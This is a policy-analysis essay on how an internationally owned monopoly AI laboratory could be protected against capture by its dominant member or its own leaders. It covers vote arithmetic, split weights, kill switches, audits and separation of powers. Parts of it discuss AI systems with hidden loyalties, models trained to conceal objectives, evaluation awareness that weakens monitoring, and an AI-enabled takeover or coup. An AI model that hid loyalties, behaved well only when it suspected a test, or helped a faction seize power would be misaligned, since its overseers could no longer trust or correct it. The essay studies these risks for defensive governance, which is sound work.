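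Both governments would already own a joint laboratory's systems, so showing them to each other would give away less than it would in talks between two separate national programmes. The harder problem is that either government, if it distrusted its partner, might send competent engineers but keep its best ones, and its best ideas, at home.

Because they distrust each other, the two powers would probably demand wide access to each other's work inside the laboratory while agreeing to keep everyone else out. Auditors from the two countries could then catch an American engineer copying model weights for Washington, but they would have no reason to report option A. Auditors from other countries would have a reason to report it, but they would need access that the United States and China could not agree to withdraw, and both would have good security reasons for refusing to grant it.

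## Keeping a monopoly AI laboratory from serving one state or its own leaders

If the United States and China ran a laboratory together, each would have engineers inside to watch the other's engineers. In a laboratory with one dominant member, the other members would have to rely on voting rules, locks and inspections. These safeguards would also have to restrain the laboratory's leaders.

### Why capture would do more damage here

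When a large shareholder steers a World Bank loan to a friendly government, the Bank can still lend fairly the next year. But if someone copied the laboratory's model weights, no later vote could undo the theft, and the other members might never learn of it because the originals would still be in place.

Using AI systems to do staff work would also make leaders less dependent on human employees. Much of what the public knows about earlier abuses came from insiders. Katharine Gun leaked the NSA's email, Scott Ritter described the American takeover of UNSCOM's radio interception, and World Bank employees eventually reported the altered *Doing Business* data. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check from politics in general. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate,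 but a small group with capable enough AI could do without them.

Davidson and his co-authors worry that leaders could train AI systems to obey them personally, that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and that a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. A monopoly laboratory would concentrate those capabilities from the start, because the treaty would forbid anyone else to build comparable systems.

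Their forecast could be wrong. AI workers might be a better check than human ones, because a system trained to report illegal orders has no career to lose. But whoever controls the training decides whether the system will report anything, and to whom.

A captor's lead might also be permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that a project's governing board would normally decide what its AI systems obey. If those systems sped up AI research enough, the project could get far enough ahead to disarm other countries or prevent them from building a rival. It would then be a world government in practice. Forethought calls this speculative and also describes a milder future in which progress slows and competitors soon catch up. That milder future is less likely under a monopoly, because the competitors have promised to stop.

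An international project would also be harder for outsiders to restrain than a national one. Outsiders could threaten a single country with war or cut off its chip supply, but a consortium might include the whole chip supply chain and leave few strong adversaries outside. Its members would therefore need better protection inside the organization.

### Votes in the "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill's January 2026 draft for Forethought is specific enough to check with arithmetic. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

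It has nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because they matter to the production of chips. Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train very large models without permission nor attack members
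- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries can vote

The United States has at least 52% of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so it could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, so it could block any of them. These include the choice of the company that builds the AI, limits on the "model spec" (the written description of how the AI should behave), deployment, the release of weights, and amendments to the treaty.

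Whether the United States could also pass them alone depends on who buys the 23%. If companies buy all of it and the laboratory counts votes only on the remaining 77%, the American share of the vote is 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. MacAskill also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so the 10% for countries in good standing might carry no votes either, which would raise the American share further.

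| Who buys the 23% | American votes if the 10% can vote | American votes if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |

If unsold shares have no votes, the bottom row would also apply on the first day, before anyone had bought shares. The United States might then have two-thirds of the votes when the members choose the company and write the first model spec.

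If the 10% can vote, other countries could end this fairly cheaply by buying a little more than one percentage point. If it cannot, they would need to buy more than 11 points. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the laboratory's equity were worth that much, each point would cost $10 billion.

MacAskill's main text closes the gap by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The treaty text in his appendix omits both this requirement and the technical checks on seizure. Under the appended text, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could amend the treaty by itself and remove any remaining protections. The omission is probably an oversight, and the founders could easily fix it by restoring the requirement or by capping American votes, as Intelsat's members did in 1973.

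The repair would leave many decisions to simple majorities. The list of major decisions does not include choosing or dismissing the laboratory's head, appointing auditors, or letting a member's own companies train systems above the general limit of 10²⁷ operations. It covers when to deploy a model but does not clearly cover how the laboratory uses the model internally before then. The list is open-ended, so members could add all of these, but the dominant member would have little reason to propose the additions.

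Most countries would have almost no voice. Half of the 10% of equity would be divided by population and half equally among countries. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get 0.9% of the equity from the first half and about 0.03% from the second. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to invest more to get one. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

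These arrangements would be temporary, but the members could keep them until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that came first. Forethought prefers to settle the permanent rules late because AGI could help people design them better. But it also warns that the first project to build AGI might by then be able to dominate everyone else. If that happens, the other countries would be asking for a fairer share of power after one member had held a majority of the votes for five years.

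### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill proposes safeguards beyond voting to prevent the United States from taking over the laboratory. He would put half of its computers in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders, and he would give the leaders of all nine countries access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the laboratory would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them required six of the nine to agree.

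In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret in this way. Two points fix a straight line, but many lines pass through any single point. Suppose the key to the weights is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If nine people each know a different point elsewhere on the line, any two of them can draw it and read off the key, while one person learns nothing. To require six people, the laboratory would use a curve that takes six points to fix.

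This would change the balance between the founders more than the votes do. The United States would need five partners to unlock a system. The Five Eyes would still be one short, so the four chip countries could block them if all four refused. But the other eight founders could unlock a system without the United States and run it on their own half of the computers.

The protection applies only while the weights are in storage. Running a system requires its weights in usable form, and a laboratory would run its systems all day. Whoever controlled the machines could try to copy the weights then. Some chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly broken such protections, and a host state could seize the hardware.

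Kill switches are meant for cases where the host state seizes the laboratory, but good security makes them hard to trigger from abroad. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a project run by the American government cut its data centres off from outside networks, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the president would have to send an order to a designated person at the site. The Dutch or Japanese government would face the same obstacle. It could post an officer beside the switch, but the host's soldiers could remove the officer before taking the building.

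Founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to use a shutdown switch. If one is enough, any of the nine governments could freeze the laboratory over an unrelated quarrel. If six must agree, the host might finish the seizure before they had spoken to one another. Turning off the machines also would not disable a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

Keeping half of the computers outside the United States may be the most useful of these measures, because it does not depend on anyone acting in time. After the Quebec Agreement failed, Britain had its scientists' knowledge but no bombs or factories. If the United States seized the laboratory, the other founders would still have working computers, but to use them they would need enough of the engineers and a copy of the weights that they could unlock.

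### Pressure on the company that builds the AI

MacAskill would have the laboratory hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The first two are American, and an American company owns the third. Employees of the hired companies would work with the running systems every day, so a government that could pressure a company might not need votes in the laboratory to influence it.

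The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a recent example of a state putting pressure on an AI laboratory. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

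A majority of the appeals court judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel supply chain risk designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both decisions. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

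The government's worry is understandable, because an army has good reason to avoid software that its supplier might alter. It would also be unsafe to let a company decide by itself what a laboratory's systems may do. But a contractor that obeyed an international treaty would also be limiting how its own government could use its models, and the United States might treat those limits as a security risk too. Even if the other members outvoted the United States on the laboratory's board, they could still be unable to protect the contractor in an American court.

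Hiring companies from two countries would make it harder for one government to pressure the contractors, since it could not punish both in the same way, but more people would handle the weights. The laboratory could instead employ the engineers itself, as UNMOVIC did with its inspectors, though the engineers would still have families and future careers in particular countries.

### AI systems that refuse improper orders

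MacAskill's treaty text would have members write the model spec so that the AI is not loyal to any single country or person. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, develops a similar idea in more detail. It proposes AI agents that generally carry out their government's instructions but refuse any action that would break a particular treaty. The agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of international law, or the treaty could have its own rules of interpretation and its own arbitrators.

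At a monopoly laboratory, such an agent might refuse to send the model weights to one member's intelligence service or to help the laboratory's head falsify a report. It would partly replace the employees who might once have refused such orders and, unlike most of them, it would work in every department at once.

The agent's protection would depend on the treaty, however, and a state that could amend the treaty on its own could make almost any order proper. A careful official might also split a forbidden project into pieces that break no rule individually and give them to different agents. Anyone who obtained the weights could train the agents to stop refusing, so they cannot replace strong security.

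The members would also need to know that the system they approved is the one running, and that it behaves as its model spec requires. A system with a hidden loyalty would violate the spec even if the text of the spec had not changed. If AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty might also pass from one generation to the next, even after the person who put it there had left.

### Audits

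An audit could catch a secret training run, an unrecorded change to the training data, or a system that treats one member differently. The auditors would need the weights, the training data, records of who had changed what, and their own computers. They would also need to work for someone other than the people they were auditing. The World Bank's treatment of the CAO suggests that the board should not be able to overrule the auditors' findings of fact.

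Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much an auditor's access to a model matters in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective it would not reveal, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded within three days. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. This is encouraging, but the auditors knew there was something to find, and nobody was tampering with the evidence, which whoever captured a laboratory would have the skill and motive to do.

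Newer systems may also be harder to test. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, based on its tests of systems before release. Anthropic found that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company had done little to estimate how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

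An AI system with a hidden loyalty could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good results would be weaker evidence that it had no such loyalty. Suspecting a test is not itself a sign of hidden loyalty, since a well-behaved system may do so too. Auditors would have to rely more on checking how the laboratory made the system, including the data, the code and the people with access at each stage. They would need to be there from the beginning, because records assembled afterwards are easier to fake.

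Companies are starting to accept outside audits, though of a much weaker kind. In September 2026 six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a four-point safety plan with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, and aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

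These audits should train some people that an international laboratory could later hire. But they are a poor model for detecting capture, because each company hires its own auditor and the only government involved is the one that other countries would most want to check. An auditor who found that a model favoured American interests might not regard this as a safety problem.

Staffing the audits would be difficult as well. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people have experience in both AI and auditing, and that a central project might already have recruited most employees of the leading companies. If a monopoly laboratory did the same, it would employ nearly everybody qualified to audit it. Its members could keep some experts outside the laboratory by paying them well and letting them work on the latest systems, but this would give them some of the access that the monopoly is meant to restrict.

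### Rotation

Some kinds of fraud need constant attention from the perpetrator. American bank regulators have long advised banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave, so that someone else does the work and may notice anything wrong. A laboratory could similarly rotate people through the posts that control the weights, the training data and the access records, and avoid replacing someone with a compatriot.

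Rotating staff between posts within the laboratory differs from the OPCW's limit on tenure because people would not have to look for another employer. Rotation would be most useful against a small group that needed to keep the same few posts for months, but it would do little against a theft that takes a few hours.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that senior staff take turns holding the power to stop a training run. Whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. At an international laboratory, rotation would also prevent one country from controlling that power permanently.

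But each time a post changes hands, another person gains access to secrets. If 12 people a year pass through a post that used to have one holder, a foreign intelligence service has 12 people to approach. Some jobs also take so long to learn that a newcomer would have to trust the predecessor's explanation of how everything works, including any irregular practices.

Rotating staff between departments would also help less as AI took over their work. If copies of the same model controlled the training data and the access records, moving them around would change nothing, because every copy would have the same disposition. The laboratory would have to use systems with different origins for different tasks, and a monopoly would leave it with few to choose from.

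### Separation of powers

At the IAEA, the same director is responsible for promoting nuclear energy and policing it, and this conflict of interest would be worse in a body that built AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes dividing the work among three teams. One would manage the project's risks, and another would estimate them, so that nobody could make a risk look smaller to justify a decision already made. An internal audit team would check the safety rules and whether the safety methods worked.

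A board of technical experts would have binding authority over these teams. Before each major stage, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project, the developers would have to present evidence that proceeding was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. The board would not decide how to use the AI strategically, which would limit the board's power.

The plan makes work easy to stop and hard to restart. Any technician who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run at once. This would make it harder for anyone who had captured the laboratory to train a special version of a system, since one suspicious technician could interrupt the work. It would also make sabotage easier, so a pause of more than about an hour would need a senior person's approval. Longer extensions would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the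 final word on whether to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed all this for a project under the American government, and her report does not cover the danger of concentrated power. Her board could copy an American nuclear safety board. The president appoints that board's five members with Senate approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. An international laboratory could instead limit how many board members share a nationality. That would help only if different countries chose the members, because a dominant country could find loyal people of many nationalities.

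Separate bodies would offer little protection if one member could fill all of them with a simple majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States might appoint the head, the auditors and the risk team. The founders could require a different majority for each appointment, for example by letting countries without a seat on the board choose the auditors. Those countries would have less reason to protect the laboratory because they don't help run it, though they might also know less about AI.

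The bodies would also need some independence from the laboratory's AI. If an auditor, a risk analyst and a board member all asked the same system to summarize the evidence, they would get essentially the same opinion, and any hidden loyalty in the system would influence all three. The bodies could instead use older systems, which are probably easier to understand but less able to follow what the newest ones are doing.

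### Transparency duties

Clark and Dolan could measure political bias at the World Bank because they eventually obtained the terms of each loan. An AI laboratory could give its members similar records of who used which system, for how long and for what general purpose. It could also publish the model spec and every change to it. A member that suspected favouritism could then compare its access with everyone else's.

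The most useful record might be an account of how the laboratory uses its computers, because secret work needs computing power too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has a million chips and cannot explain what 3% of them, or 30,000, were doing. If one AI worker needs eight chips, those chips could secretly run 3,750 workers around the clock. An auditor could find the unexplained use without learning anything about how the laboratory builds its systems, so members could share these accounts more freely than research results.

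Such records are useful only if the people they describe cannot edit them. The laboratory could send a copy of each entry to several countries as it creates it, which would make entries hard to alter later. This would not prevent false entries, however. A job labelled "security testing" might really be an attack on another country's network, so someone would still have to inspect a sample of the jobs.

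Member governments could also misuse the records. A hostile intelligence service that saw a list of security tests would learn which weaknesses the laboratory was worried about. The laboratory would therefore have a sound reason to withhold some entries, but its leaders could use the same reason to hide their own misconduct. An outside panel could decide which entries to withhold and set a date for releasing each one to all members.

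Employees could report some abuses that other safeguards miss, if the rules let them speak. Under the secrecy agreements that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, they could go to prison for it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine a technical disagreement. The employee could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal. To handle complaints about capture, an international version would need panel members from several countries and a right to inform every member government. Otherwise, an engineer who had seen the model weights go to one state might have to report it to a panel chosen by that state.

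## Whether dominance by the strongest member is the price of a workable monopoly

Most of these safeguards would need the consent of the country they restrain most, and that country might refuse to join unless it got what it wanted on some issues. Existing organizations show what powerful members and leaders have demanded or taken, and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Channel of influence | Who gained | How long it stayed hidden | What followed |
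|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank loans to friendly countries | Pressure from large shareholders, or staff guessing their wishes | Mainly the United States and the borrowers | Decades, until researchers found the pattern | The World Bank released its loan conditions |
| Unpaid UN dues | Money and threats to leave | The United States, when the UN could meet its demands | Never hidden | A 2026 trial rule ended refunds of money the UN never received |
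| Senior posts reserved by custom | Appointments | The United States, Europeans and other permanent members | Never hidden | A 1992 resolution that nobody can enforce |
| UNSCOM's radio interception | A single supplier of intelligence | The United States | About ten months | UNMOVIC paid its own inspectors and gave no intelligence in return |
| Antennas reportedly hidden in the equipment that relayed UNSCOM's camera pictures | Technicians on loan | The United States | About three years | The same reforms |
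| Decrypted UN video calls | Spying by the host state | The United States | About a year | An American promise not to monitor the UN |
| José Bustani's dismissal from the OPCW | A threat to funding, then a special vote | The United States | The vote was public, but the motive was disputed | A tribunal annulled it 15 months later |
| China's *Doing Business* ranking | Staff keen to please a member during talks on capital | China | Almost three years | The World Bank ended the rankings |
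| UNOPS investments | Leaders' control of large reserves | One family's companies and the deputy head | Several years | Dismissal and an order to repay $58.8 million |

In most of these cases, the organization needed something from the state that gained, such as money or intelligence. Voting power mattered less, since China gained influence at the World Bank with only a small share of the votes. The remedies mostly made a repeat harder without undoing the gain. For example, the United States kept its intercepts, and Bustani's successor stayed in office.

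Secrecy varied much more. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that the American campaign against Bustani went on publicly for nearly three months, and 43 delegations still abstained. Only the motive was in doubt. According to the Sun Journal, a former deputy to John Bolton, who was an American undersecretary of state at the time, later said Bolton felt Bustani "had to go", particularly because Bustani was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad.

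Capture probably tends to stay hidden for longer than the table shows, because the table can't include cases nobody has discovered. Even ten months of hidden capture could be too long at an AI laboratory.

### The argument for accepting a dominant member

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No AI monopoly can work without the states that lead in AI.
2. Those states will not join unless they expect to prevail on what matters most to them.
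3. So anyone who wants a monopoly has to accept some dominance.

MacAskill relies on a similar argument when he gives the United States 52% of the votes in his draft treaty. In Forethought's plan, he says the reason is feasibility.

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) offers a theory of why weaker members might agree to such terms. A country with a good alternative to an organization cannot convincingly promise to obey rules that would badly hurt it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker countries can make that promise because they lack such an alternative. The two sides therefore make a trade, usually unspoken. In ordinary times, the weaker members get more formal power than their strength would justify. In return, they let the strongest member take temporary control by informal means when it cares intensely about a decision.

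Meddling has to do the strong state some harm, usually through bad publicity, or it would meddle constantly. If the harm is too great, the strong state may lose interest in the organization. Stone also expects other governments to defer to the strong state when their own key interests are not involved, which may explain many of the abstentions in the vote on Bustani.

Temporary members of the Security Council appear to get favours from the IMF, which fits the theory reasonably well. But Stone also warns in *Controlling Institutions* that the IMF had tilted so far towards American preferences that it had lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries.

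The lawyers who investigated *Doing Business* described similar reasoning inside the World Bank. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* says they reported that Kristalina Georgieva thanked an official for doing his "bit for multilateralism". If their account is right, she saw a better ranking for China as a way to keep an important member's support. Georgieva rejects their findings about her role.

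An invented example shows how Stone's trade works and how it could fail at an AI laboratory. Suppose an organization makes 20 decisions, and each is worth 1 to every member if everyone follows the rules, except that in one emergency the strongest member would lose 25 by following them. If that member always had to follow the rules, it would end up with 19 − 25 = −6, so it would stay out and the organization would never start. If the others let it break the rules in the emergency, each of them loses 5 but still ends up with 19 − 5 = 14.

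Now suppose breaking the rules means copying the laboratory's best system, and each of the other members loses 100 as a result. They each end up with −81. The trade depends on the strong state's control being temporary, but a copy of the model weights is permanent.

The other countries might still join. MacAskill points out that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, countries left out would risk losing all their power. If being left out is worth −100 to them and joining is worth −81, they are better off joining. They would then accept almost any terms, so their signatures would be poor evidence that the terms were fair.

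### Ikenberry's more hopeful theory

John Ikenberry, another political scientist, thinks strong states sometimes accept real limits on their power because they benefit from doing so. In *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000), he argues that a country that suddenly gains superiority by winning a major war can dominate the others, go home and abandon them, or build institutions that restrain its own power. Restraint means giving up some advantages at first, but weaker states are more likely to give lasting support to an order that suits the winner if they do not fear domination. Ikenberry uses this argument to explain why the United States led the creation of the UN, the IMF, the World Bank and NATO between 1944 and 1951.

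Ikenberry argues that a state with a larger lead can more easily give up short-term gains in return for other countries' consent. That is encouraging for an AI laboratory. But a government makes this bargain because it expects to need that consent later, and it would have much less reason to make it if it believed that AI would make its lead permanent. Ikenberry also thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, which would be a problem for a laboratory that included China.

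Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that such institutions limit the strongest state. Recent American behaviour somewhat supports that doubt. The United States has left the WHO without paying its dues, is about to leave UNESCO for the third time, and has sanctioned the International Criminal Court. These cases are an imperfect test, because Ikenberry's main evidence was the order among industrial democracies, and all three organizations have a much broader membership.

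### Whether the premises hold

A monopoly would almost certainly need the leading states, because one that left out the United States or China would have a serious competitor from the start. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

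The claim that leading states insist on prevailing is less well supported. The best counterexample is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on its council. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, provides only about a fifth of the budget. The United States is not a member, but it helped pay for CERN's collider and sent physicists to work there after Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993.

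However, CERN's research threatens nobody's security. A government can accept losing a vote about the next detector, and there is little to steal because the laboratory publishes its results. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a "CERN for AGI" could stop theft by staff from all over the world, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. CERN shows that powerful states will share control when little is at stake, but on nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union refused to join a body in which it expected to be outvoted.

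How much dominance the strongest member can demand also depends on what the others can withhold. Forethought lists several threats they could make against the United States. Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could stop supplying it, or supply China instead. Other governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. MacAskill recommends that these countries form a coalition before approaching Washington.

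He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because his plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. By the same reasoning, partners who wanted to deny it a majority would need much more credible threats. That would be difficult even for the Netherlands, because its most advanced chipmaking machines use light sources made in San Diego, which the United States could withhold in retaliation.

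So far, governments have asked for much less than a share in a laboratory. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

### Accepting open power without accepting secret capture

Even if both premises are true, they do not show what kind of dominance the other members must accept. The United States could have a majority of the votes without having secret access to the weights. The other members can read about the voting majority in the treaty before they sign, but not about the secret access.

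The founders could even reverse Stone's trade by giving the strongest member more formal power than the others would like, if in return it accepts audits and access records that make informal favours difficult. Stone argues that informal influence is easier to exert where an organization's executives have wide discretion, and harder where judges must justify their decisions in legal terms. An independent tribunal with authority over access to the weights would therefore help limit that influence.

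Emergencies are harder to plan for, because nobody can list them all in advance. But a treaty can include an emergency power that expires. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the head of the proposed agency could change certain limits on AI development immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved them. A laboratory's strongest member could have a similar power to pause a training run or delay a release. That member should have no emergency right to copy the weights, because the copy would outlast the emergency.

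This compromise would still be fragile. A member with most of the votes might use them to choose friendly auditors, and the Bustani case shows that other governments may let a powerful state openly break the rules.

A country that leaves the WHO loses some of its access to information about disease, but a country that leaves a monopoly AI laboratory might take the technology with it. Its alternative to membership would therefore improve with every new system, while the other members' alternatives would get worse because they would have stopped developing advanced AI themselves. The strongest member could demand better terms each year, whereas at Intelsat the American share of the votes fell when the members renegotiated.

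### Alternatives to a monopoly laboratory

Someone who thinks a workable monopoly isn't worth dominance by its strongest member could prefer another way of organizing AI development. The comparison here covers only capture, not how well each option would prevent accidents or a race.

The simplest alternative is one national project. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have to take charge because private companies could not protect the technology from China or be trusted with so much power. The United States could not capture such a project in the sense used here, because serving the United States would be its declared purpose, but the country's leaders still could. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that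 Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. An American project would also give no say to the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere.

Bostrom prefers "open global investment", in which people and governments around the world can buy shares in regulated companies. Its main protection against capture is property law, which is better tested than any new treaty would be. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries, including the host country, would have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company.

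He supports the idea with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For a national project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any, it would be 0.96.

A few shareholders can control a company even when its shares are widely owned. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share carries one vote and a special share, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. If only 1% of the shares were special, they would carry 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that he would like voting rights to be widely spread too.

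The more serious objection is that the host government would keep considerable power over the company, including the power to vet staff and halt development. Bostrom accepts that fast progress may require "an unusually close coupling between the company and the government". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can already put on a company.

If there were several international laboratories, members could leave one for another, and outsiders could compare the laboratories' accounts of their systems. Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to proposing this with their network of fewer than ten laboratories, but those would be closely coordinated and might not check one another. Independent laboratories could easily form around rival powers, each with its own dominant member. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that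 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to create a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. This shows that international AI bodies need not all form around the United States, though the organization is not a laboratory.

A coalition of middle powers could avoid having a dominant member. Stone finds that in organizations without one, a handful of major members share informal influence. Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, make the fullest case for such a coalition. They argue that other countries risk losing access to American or Chinese AI if they rely on it, and falling behind if they avoid it. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure exaggerates the coalition's strength, because it includes people who left those countries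 and may not want to return.

The coalition would still depend on the United States for chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so Washington could threaten it from outside, much as it has threatened the International Criminal Court. The cost may also be too high. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, growing 2.4-fold a year, which implies about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought's figure for the end of the decade is $1 trillion, about 26 times as much.

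The last option is a general halt, with no laboratory. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. Under a halt, the agency in charge would have inspectors but no advanced AI of its own, so a state would gain much less by capturing it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* proposes such an agency, with a council of 15 members that each have one vote and no veto. Five of them would be the permanent members of the Security Council. Appointing or dismissing the agency's head would take a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the ten elected members could do either without the support of any permanent member. The article that sets up the agency does not require a reason or a hearing for a dismissal, which would leave its head as vulnerable to dismissal as Bustani was.

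The argument that a workable monopoly requires dominance by its strongest member also applies to a halt. A halt would need the United States and China to take part, and they might reject a council that could outvote them, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Inspectors would also need help finding secret data centres. The draft treaty lets members use their own satellites and signals intelligence for verification, so the agency could come to depend on one country's intelligence, as UNSCOM did.
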